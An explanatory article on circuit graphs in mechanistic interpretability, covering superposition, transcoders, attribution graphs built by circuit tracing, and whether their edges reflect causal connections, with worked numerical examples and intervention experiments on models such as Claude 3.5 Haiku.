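# Circuit graphs of neural networks and whether their connections are causal

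## Features, circuits and three senses of connection

A circuit graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a neural network produces some behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a particular word. Its nodes stand for small units of the network's activity, and its arrows, or edges, stand for the effect of one unit on another. The graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field disagree about whether an edge represents a causal connection in the network. Some build a simplified substitute for the network, trace the connections in the substitute and then test them on the original. Others trace connections directly between the network's own units. Still others hold that a graph supports no causal claim until its makers have stated the assumptions behind it.

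### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, which in shortened notation is

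$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are what each layer's two parts added. At the end the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between token positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each computes an attention pattern, the weights that determine how much information a token receives from each earlier one. Different matrices determine where a head moves information from and what information it moves.

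The MLP works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to it (the simplest, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one, so they have to share those dimensions.

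### From neurons to features

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which makes them poor nodes for a graph, though they would otherwise be the obvious choice. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these had something subtle in common, they generated images that excite the neuron, and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

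The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, which responds to wheels low in its field of view and windows above them. The next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together, so the network needs one fewer neuron.

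*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colours. Two numbers can represent three colours if red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1) and purple is (1, 1). Purple then looks the same as red and blue at once, so the scheme works only if red and blue seldom occur together. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that any one input involves few of the concepts a network represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, because of sparsity, most of the possible collisions never happen at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this on very small networks, including one that had to store five concepts in two dimensions, and varied how rare the concepts were. When concepts are rare enough, such networks store more of them than they have dimensions.

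Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise in a network that has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Researchers who trace neurons directly now also dispute how polysemantic neurons are.

If concepts do lie along overlapping directions, a researcher can try to learn those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network. It approximates the activity at one point in the model as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, a rarely active unit that ideally stands for one concept.

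An autoencoder describes what the activity at some point in a network represents, but not how the network got from one point to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames to illustrate the difficulty. In its example, a feature for Polish surnames, just before an MLP layer, helps to activate a feature just after it on one input. This does not establish whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature could fire on another input while the later feature stays inactive. The path between the two features runs through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the answer for one input does not carry over to others.

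Their remedy was the transcoder, which imitates the layer. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the activity of each feature. Every feature has one vector with which it reads from the stream (a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$) and one that it writes (a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$). Training minimises

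$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared term penalises wrong outputs, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises activity, so most features stay at zero on any given token. Replacing $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ with $x$ turns the formula into one for an autoencoder. Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of the open model Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

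A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this kind, with 163,840 features in each transcoder. The features of a cross-layer transcoder read at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Both kinds of features belong to the transcoder rather than to the original model. A transcoder is trained to match the original outputs, which does not guarantee that it computes them in the same way. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, who drew graphs of this kind for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, warn that their substitute may use different mechanisms from the original model.

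### Circuits and interventions

The word "circuit" comes from 2020 work on InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, a set of units together with the weights that join them. In their best-known example, strong positive weights connect simpler curve detectors to a more complex one. These weights are arranged along the shape of the curve, so one can tell from them how the unit detects curves.

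Those edges were the network's own weights. The term has since widened, and Barez and colleagues use it for graphs whose nodes can be attention heads, whole MLP layers or features, and whose edges represent information passing between them. When the nodes are transcoder features, the edges connect parts of a tool that researchers trained on the network.

An edge is a hypothesis about what would happen to one unit if another changed. Researchers test it by intervention, which means changing a unit's activity and observing the effects. They may set the activity to zero, scale it up or down, or replace it with its value on a different input.

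Intervention is the second of three levels of causal questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a medical example of each. Association, the lowest level, concerns what we can learn about one thing by observing another, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as whether taking an aspirin will stop a headache. Counterfactuals, the highest level, concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a headache that stopped after an aspirin would have stopped without it. Knowledge at a higher level answers the questions below it, but *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that higher-level questions do not in general reduce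 to lower-level ones. For example, even unlimited records of who took aspirin and who felt better cannot show what the aspirin did without further assumptions.

The same levels apply to two features, A and B. A researcher can ask how often they are active on the same token, what happens to B if A is set to zero, or whether B would have fired without A on a particular prompt where both fired. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability methods by which of these questions they can answer.

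### Three ways for two features to be connected

"Connected" can mean that a weight joins two features, that they tend to be active together, or that one drives the other. Three invented pairs of features show how much these senses can differ. In each pair, A sits in an earlier layer than B, both act at the same token position, and B fires only when its total input passes a threshold. The virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection, found by multiplying what A writes by what B reads. Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights for whole layers. They exist because layers only add to the residual stream, so a much later layer can still read what an early one wrote.

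| Pair | Virtual weight | Active together on real text | Effect on B of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" | 0.6 | Often | B's input falls |
| Two: "Polish surname" and "closing bracket in code" | 3.0 | Never | None: B was silent anyway |
| Three: "web address" and "internet protocol" | 0 | Always | None |

In pair one, suppose the Copenhagen feature has an activity of 2 on some prompt. It then adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the input of the Denmark feature. This connection is causal, because setting Copenhagen to zero lowers Denmark's input by exactly 1.2, which may be enough to make Denmark inactive.

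Pair two has a weight five times as large, but it has no effect on real text. When the surname feature fires with an activity of 2, it adds 6 to the bracket feature's input. The other inputs always hold the bracket feature below its threshold, so it stays at zero and passes nothing on, with or without the surname. Such weights exist because millions of features write to and read from a stream with far fewer dimensions, so what one feature writes inevitably overlaps with what some unrelated feature reads. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games.

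A connection similar to pair two appears in a trained network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note on a one-layer transformer, looks at the direct weights from the token "IN" to each possible next token. The largest is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the network mostly outweigh this weight, but whenever it does affect the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

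A large weight between two features that never fire together can still matter, though. If the weight from A to B is negative, A may be preventing B from firing, which would explain why they never fire together.

The features in pair three have a common cause. The token "http" triggers both, and nothing else triggers either, so their activity matches perfectly. But the weight between them is zero, and removing A leaves B unchanged, because each responds to the token independently. A researcher with only recordings of activity would rate this pair the best connected of the three, while one with only the weights would choose pair two. Identifying Copenhagen and Denmark as the best-connected pair requires both recordings and weights, or an intervention.

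Neuroscientists faced the same ambiguity with brains and named each sense separately. *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data* describes structural connectivity as the physical layout of fibre pathways. This roughly corresponds to a weight in a neural network. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) distinguish functional connectivity, which is statistical dependence between two neural systems, from effective connectivity, which is the influence of one on the other. Effective connectivity, they add, always rests on an explicit model of the causal influences, so a claim that one system drives another is first of all a claim about that model.

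The same holds for pair one if its features come from transcoders. The 1.2 is exact in the substitute model that the transcoders make up. But the original network has neurons where the substitute has these features, and those neurons might compute "Denmark" directly from the token, without going through "Copenhagen". The edge would then describe a causal connection that exists in the substitute but not in the original network. To interpret an edge in a circuit graph, a reader therefore needs to know which kind of connection it stands for and in which of the two models that connection holds.

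## How a graph of feature connections is built

Circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, produces graphs whose nodes are transcoder features. The researcher trains a transcoder on the whole network, replaces the network's MLP layers with it, corrects the result to match the network exactly on one prompt, and then draws the graph. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on a small research model with 18 layers and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

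### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The training data are recordings. The researchers run text through the original network and save what enters and leaves the MLP at every layer, for each token. Like the network, the cross-layer transcoder has layers, and its features at layer $\ell$ take their activity from the residual stream $x^\ell$:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

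Multiplying a feature's row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ by the stream gives a number, the feature's input, which JumpReLU compares with a threshold. The feature's activity equals its input above the threshold and is zero below it. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.6 gives an activity of 0.6, and an input of 0.4 gives an activity of 0, whereas an ordinary ReLU would give 0.4.

The active features then write their predictions of the MLP outputs:

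$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

For layer 3, the transcoder adds up what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write to that layer. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The transcoder for the 18-layer model has 17 layers because one of the model's layers lacks an MLP. A feature in the transcoder's first layer therefore has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature in its last layer has one.

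This design reduces the number of repeated features. In many networks, the vectors in the residual stream grow exponentially from layer to layer, so an early layer's output becomes relatively small unless later layers keep amplifying it. If each layer has its own transcoder, every round of amplification needs its own feature, and the graph contains many near-copies. A single cross-layer feature can replace them all because it can write to several layers. But this also lets the transcoder rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of single steps, a risk that *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model.

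Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first, the reconstruction loss, is the squared error of a per-layer transcoder summed over all layers, where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output. The sparsity penalty multiplies the activity of each feature $i$ by the length of that feature's decoder vectors, concatenated into one vector. Without this factor, the transcoder could lower the penalty without changing its predictions by halving every activity and doubling every decoder vector. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so once a feature is clearly active, further activity adds almost nothing to the penalty. The total is therefore close to a count of active features, whereas the penalty Dunefsky and colleagues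 used keeps growing with activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters, and $c$ sets how soon the penalty levels off.

Ameisen and colleagues want sparse connections between features and the same intermediate steps as the original model, but this training loss rewards neither.

They trained transcoders of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features. These are the figures for the largest:

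| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| L0 (average active features per token) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

On an average token in Haiku, about one feature in 128,000 is active, and the transcoder misses roughly a fifth of the MLPs' output. The sparsity is partly a choice. The team aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because that gave graphs they could interpret, and they raised Haiku's sparsity penalty as the transcoders grew to keep L0 from rising. Training takes a lot of compute, but academic groups can still do it. The team estimates that a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,800 hours.

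### From the transcoder to a match on one prompt

A replacement model uses the trained transcoder in place of the network's MLPs. It processes a prompt as usual, including attention, until the residual stream reaches an MLP. The transcoder then computes its features for that layer and replaces the MLP's output with the summed contributions of those features and the features from earlier layers.

Errors build up across the layers of a replacement model. Layer 2 receives a stream that already contains layer 1's errors, and the transcoder was not trained on such streams. The replacement for the 18-layer model, using its largest transcoder, had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Replacement models built from per-layer transcoders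 matched the original less often.

A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to study. They run the original on the prompt and store its attention patterns and its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which a transformer rescales the stream before a layer reads it. The local model uses these stored values instead of computing its own. At every layer and token position, the researchers also add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. If the MLP wrote 5.0 in some dimension and the features wrote 4.2, the local model adds a constant 0.8. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which describes how the company rebuilt the method, explains that these corrections preserve the original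 MLP outputs.

Every activation and logit in the local model now equals its counterpart in the original. This match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because the corrections guarantee it. They would produce the same match even if the transcoder's features never fired. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. The local model departs from the original because its corrections stay fixed. If a researcher suppresses a feature, the transcoder error that was 0.8 might change to 0.3 or 2.0, but the local model still adds 0.8.

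With these values frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. An attention head with a fixed pattern only multiplies what it moves by a constant matrix, dividing by a stored number is also linear, and the transcoder has replaced the MLP's nonlinear neurons. However, because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did.

### Nodes and edges

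An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model gets from the prompt to the next token. It starts from embedding nodes, which stand for the tokens of the prompt. Feature nodes stand for active features, with a separate node for each position where a feature fires. Error nodes stand for the corrections, one for each layer and position. They feed other nodes but have no inputs, because the method does not explain where the missing activity came from. Output nodes stand for the most likely next tokens, with enough included to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the cases Ameisen and colleagues studied, fewer than three were enough.

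The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activity multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight covers every route by which something that $s$ writes can reach $t$ without passing through another feature. In slightly simplified notation,

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \left(d_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t, \qquad J_{\ell} = \sum_{p} \pi_p$$

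Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the vector with which $t$ reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a vector changes between $s$ and $t$. It is the sum of the matrices $\pi_p$ over all linear paths $p$, where each $\pi_p$ is a product with one factor per step. If the vector stays in the residual stream, the factor is the identity matrix. If an attention head moves it to another position, the factor is the head's attention weight times the head's matrix.

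When both features are at the same token position and no head contributes, $w$ is just the virtual weight, such as the 0.6 between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark". Only attention heads can connect features at different positions. Suppose one head gives the source's token an attention weight of 0.5, and what it delivers overlaps with the target's reading vector by 0.8. For a second head, these values are 0.1 and 2. Then $w$ is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.6, but only for this prompt. On another prompt, the heads may attend to other tokens, and the same two features may have no connection.

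Because every path is linear, a feature's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

If the transcoder has bias terms, each adds a constant to this sum. The edges therefore account for all of a feature's input, although some may come from error nodes. One graph shows how the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". For a feature that promotes "DA", the two largest inputs that Ameisen and colleagues list are +0.098 from a "Digital" feature and +0.083 from an "Analytics" feature. The third largest, +0.071, comes from an error node at layer 12. More than 30 smaller inputs follow, a few of them negative.

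Computing the edges into a target takes one backward pass, the operation that finds gradients in training. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a pass that starts from the target's input and treats the frozen parts as constants gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on that target. Repeating this for each active feature and each output completes the graph. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features, so for long prompts researchers can start from the output and compute incoming edges only for the most important nodes found so far.

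### A small graph worked through

In the following invented graph, all biases are zero and feature T has a threshold of 0.5. T receives input from features A and B and from an error node. Both T and A connect directly to the output.

| Edge | Activity × weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A → T | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B → T | 1 × (−0.4) | −0.4 |
| Error → T | constant | 0.2 |
| T → output | 1 × 3 | 3.0 |
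| A → output | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |

The three inputs to T add up to 1.0, which is above the threshold, so T fires at 1.0. The output receives 3 from T and 1 from A, a total of 4.

A's importance to the output depends on both its routes, the direct one and the one through T. To combine such routes, Ameisen and colleagues first drop the signs of all edges and divide the edges into each node by their sum, which turns them into shares. They put the shares into a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (The bold letters are matrices and have nothing to do with features A and B.) Multiplying the shares along a route gives the strength of that route. The square of the matrix adds up all routes of two steps, the cube all routes of three, and so on, so the total influence of every node on every other is

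$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - I$$

The sum always comes to an end, because edges only lead forward through the network and no route can go on forever.

In the small graph, the absolute values of the inputs to T add up to 1.8. A provides 1.2 of this total, a fraction of 0.67, while B provides 0.22 and the error 0.11. The output gets 0.75 of its input from T and 0.25 directly from A. A's total influence on the output, both direct and through T, is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.75. B's influence is 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.17, and the error's is 0.75 × 0.11 = 0.08.

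These shares differ from what happens when someone removes a node:

| Node | Influence on the output | Output after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 | −4 |
| B | 0.17 | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| Error | 0.08 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

Without B, the input to T rises to 1.4 and the output to 3 × 1.4 + 1 = 5.2. B was lowering the output, but its influence of 0.17 doesn't show this because influence has no sign.

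Removing A leaves T with an input of −0.2, so T switches off. A's direct contribution also disappears, and the output falls by 4 to 0. This loss is four times the edge from A to the output. Including A's indirect route through T gives a predicted loss of 1.0 + 1.2 × 3 = 4.6, which is too large because T's activity cannot go below zero. The effects of smaller changes can be just as hard to predict from the edges. If effects were proportional, halving A's activity would lower the output by 2.3, to 1.7. Instead, T's input drops to 0.4, just below the threshold, and the output falls to 0.5.

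### Measuring how much is error

Since the local model matches the original even when the transcoder is poor, researchers need to measure how much of the computation depends on features and how much on the corrections. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. Completeness is the share of nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to an error node.

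If A and B in the small graph are free of error, T gets 0.89 of its input from features and the output gets all of it. With weights of 0.75 for T and 1 for the output, completeness is 0.95. The replacement score is 0.92, the combined influence of A and B. The two scores differ more in deeper graphs. If every node got a tenth of its input from errors, completeness would be 0.9 at any depth, but the replacement score would fall to 0.9⁵, or 0.59, over a chain of five such nodes.

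Real graphs also show a gap between the completeness and replacement scores. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone", a graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. The per-layer transcoders lost only slightly more at each node, but their graphs tend to have longer chains. Across a test set of random prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change, and adding features helped less and less.

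Both scores describe the local replacement model, so a graph with no error nodes could still contain steps that don't occur in the original network.

### Pruning and labelling

A complete graph is too large to read. At 88 active features per token, a ten-token prompt gives about 880 feature nodes, plus 170 error nodes, one for each token in each of the 17 layers. The number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts.

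The algorithm uses the influence matrix to prune the graph. It ranks nodes by their influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output token, and keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the two percentages are arbitrary; they picked them by hand to get graphs of a manageable size.

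The following figures come from one prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model continues with "SG". For this comparison, anything that pruning removes is treated as error.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers its completeness by 0.17. Pruning can also remove nodes that matter. In the small graph, A and T hold 86% of the total influence, so a cut at 90% would keep those two and drop B. The pruned graph would then not show that anything was reducing the output.

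People name most of the remaining nodes by looking at passages of text on which a feature fires and at the tokens it promotes. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, while many in late layers promote a particular word and get labels like "say DAG". The team found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but people also make mistakes. When the team studied how Haiku adds two numbers, they mistook a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 as final digits for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next in the example texts.

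Researchers also merge nodes that play the same role. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues draw them as one box, which they call a supernode. None of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. Most published diagrams show supernodes, so a single arrow may summarise dozens of edges.

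### Earlier methods

*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, had already connected sparse features from autoencoders into graphs. Each edge, as Hanna and colleagues describe it, stands for the direct effect of one feature on another. The simplest way to measure a feature's importance is to set it to zero and run the network again, but this takes a separate run for every active feature. Marks and colleagues instead estimated the effects from gradients, which is faster but less accurate. A gradient gives the slope at the current activity, and multiplying the slope by the activity predicts the effect of removing the feature only if the response is a straight line. In the small graph, the estimate for removing A is the 4.6 computed above, but the actual loss is 4. Even direct edges between autoencoder features have this problem, because the MLP's neurons lie between the features.

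With the per-layer transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, the direct effect of one feature on another is the product of the source feature's activity, which depends on the input, and a weight that does not. They trained such transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences that call for a number greater than an earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues follow the same logic and add cross-layer features, error nodes and a pruning algorithm that takes the whole graph into account.

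### Open tools

Anthropic did not release the transcoders for its own models, so other groups had to rebuild the method on open models. Given a prompt and a set of transcoders, the circuit-tracer library computes, prunes and displays graphs, and lets users change features and see the effects. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Per-layer transcoders exist for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and most of the Qwen3 family, and cross-layer transcoders exist for Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. People who do not program can use the library through the website Neuronpedia, where users had made over 7,000 graphs when researchers from five organisations compared their replications.

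In that comparison, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors found that cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones on GPT-2 even with equal numbers of parameters, though not dramatically. They also found that the best way to get a graph of a given size is to train a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the graph to that size.

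In one test on GPT-2, extra training of the transcoder to reproduce the network's final output cut the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can thus get better at imitating the original's answers while its features account for slightly less of the computation that leads to them. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, tried training directly for a high replacement score and got unstable, noisy results.

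*CLT-Forge* is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which had been the hardest part for outsiders. Its developers trained one with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2.

Labelling and grouping are now partly automatic too. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each node a profile of how much each input token contributes to it and how much it contributes to each candidate output. The system groups nodes with similar profiles, uses one language model to describe each group, and scores each description by how well another language model can predict the group's profile from the description alone. On questions about the capitals of US states, the automatic descriptions did about as well as human ones at predicting which input tokens mattered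 (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better at predicting effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The graphs in these experiments had neurons as nodes, but the method would also work with transcoder features.

In graphs built from transcoders, the edges are causal in the local replacement model by construction. Lowering A from 2 to 1.8 in the small graph reduces T's input by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The output falls by 0.36 through T and by another 0.1 directly. These effects can be calculated without an experiment because the attention patterns, denominators and errors are constants. In the original network, none of these are constants, so the edge is a prediction that needs testing.

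## The case that traced graphs reveal mechanisms

The researchers who developed circuit tracing treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. A path such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely" describes the substitute model. They accept it as a mechanism of the original network only if changing A there has the effects the path implies. Ameisen and colleagues judge a method by how far it "produces valid hypotheses about model behaviors".

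Researchers start from a graph because the mechanisms inside a network are hard to guess. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this to the cataloguing of finch beaks that inspired the theory of evolution, where observation supplied the ideas to test. Once a researcher has a specific guess, simpler tools can often check it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the method worked, a trained reader could spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within an hour or two, though testing the findings could take longer.

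To test a path, the researchers first label the features and group them into supernodes. They then run the original network on the same prompt and change one group's activity, usually by multiplying it by a negative number. They apply the change to the original network's MLP outputs and keep the attention patterns fixed. If A feeds B directly, removing A's contribution is almost certain to lower B's input, because a fixed weight joins the two. The more informative results are the effects on the output and on any feature that A reaches only through B.

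### Parallel paths in an acronym and a fact

In the 18-layer model's graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt, three main paths lead to "DAG", one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features feed into features that promote its initial in the correct position, and these feed into a group of "say DAG" features.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group's activity in turn. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. The "say DA" group weakened when they suppressed "Digital" and also when they suppressed "Analytics", as it should if it combines the two letters. But suppressing "say _A" or "say DA" at this strength barely affected the output. The "say _A" group has only one feature, while "say D_" has six. Suppressing "say _A" five times as strongly did affect the output. The word "National" has almost no influence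 in the graph. The team suspects it acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", giving it a probability of 65%. One path in the graph starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, including football. Another starts from the name and leads to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

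If these paths run in parallel, suppressing the start of one should hurt the answer but leave the other path largely intact. In a single chain, suppressing an early link would weaken every later one. The results fit parallel paths. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second path also had a large effect on the answer.

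The labels are rough, though, since the "Michael Jordan" group includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for the group as a whole much more strongly than for a unit that represents Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths in Haiku, where features for familiar names also suppress a default "can't answer" response.

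### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also studied how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so for addition they knew exactly when each feature fires. The graph has separate paths for the final digit and for the rough size of the answer. (There are in fact two rough paths, of different precision, which the table merges.)

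| Step | Final digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" | "about 30", "about 59" |
| Combine them | "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | "about 36 plus about 60" |
| Describe the sum | "ends in 5" | "about 92" |

Later features combine the two results, and 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The features in the middle row act like entries in an addition table, and a short calculation shows why some such step is necessary. Suppose a feature received its input straight from features for the two numbers $a$ and $b$. Its input would be a sum of separate contributions, $h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$, and therefore

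$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" must fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each digit adds a fixed amount to the feature's input, the inputs for these two problems have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. When the first two inputs both exceed the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must exceed it as well, and the feature fires for a wrong sum. No feature can therefore recognise a sum in one step. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same constraint applies to neurons, so there is reason to expect an intermediate step in the original network as well as in the substitute.

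The interventions confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole final-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Suppressing the "about 30" or "about 59" features did the reverse.

The effects on the answer were less consistent. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would give the final 8, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt". Both answers have the correct tens digit and the wrong final digit, as the two-path account implies, but the account does not explain which wrong digit appears.

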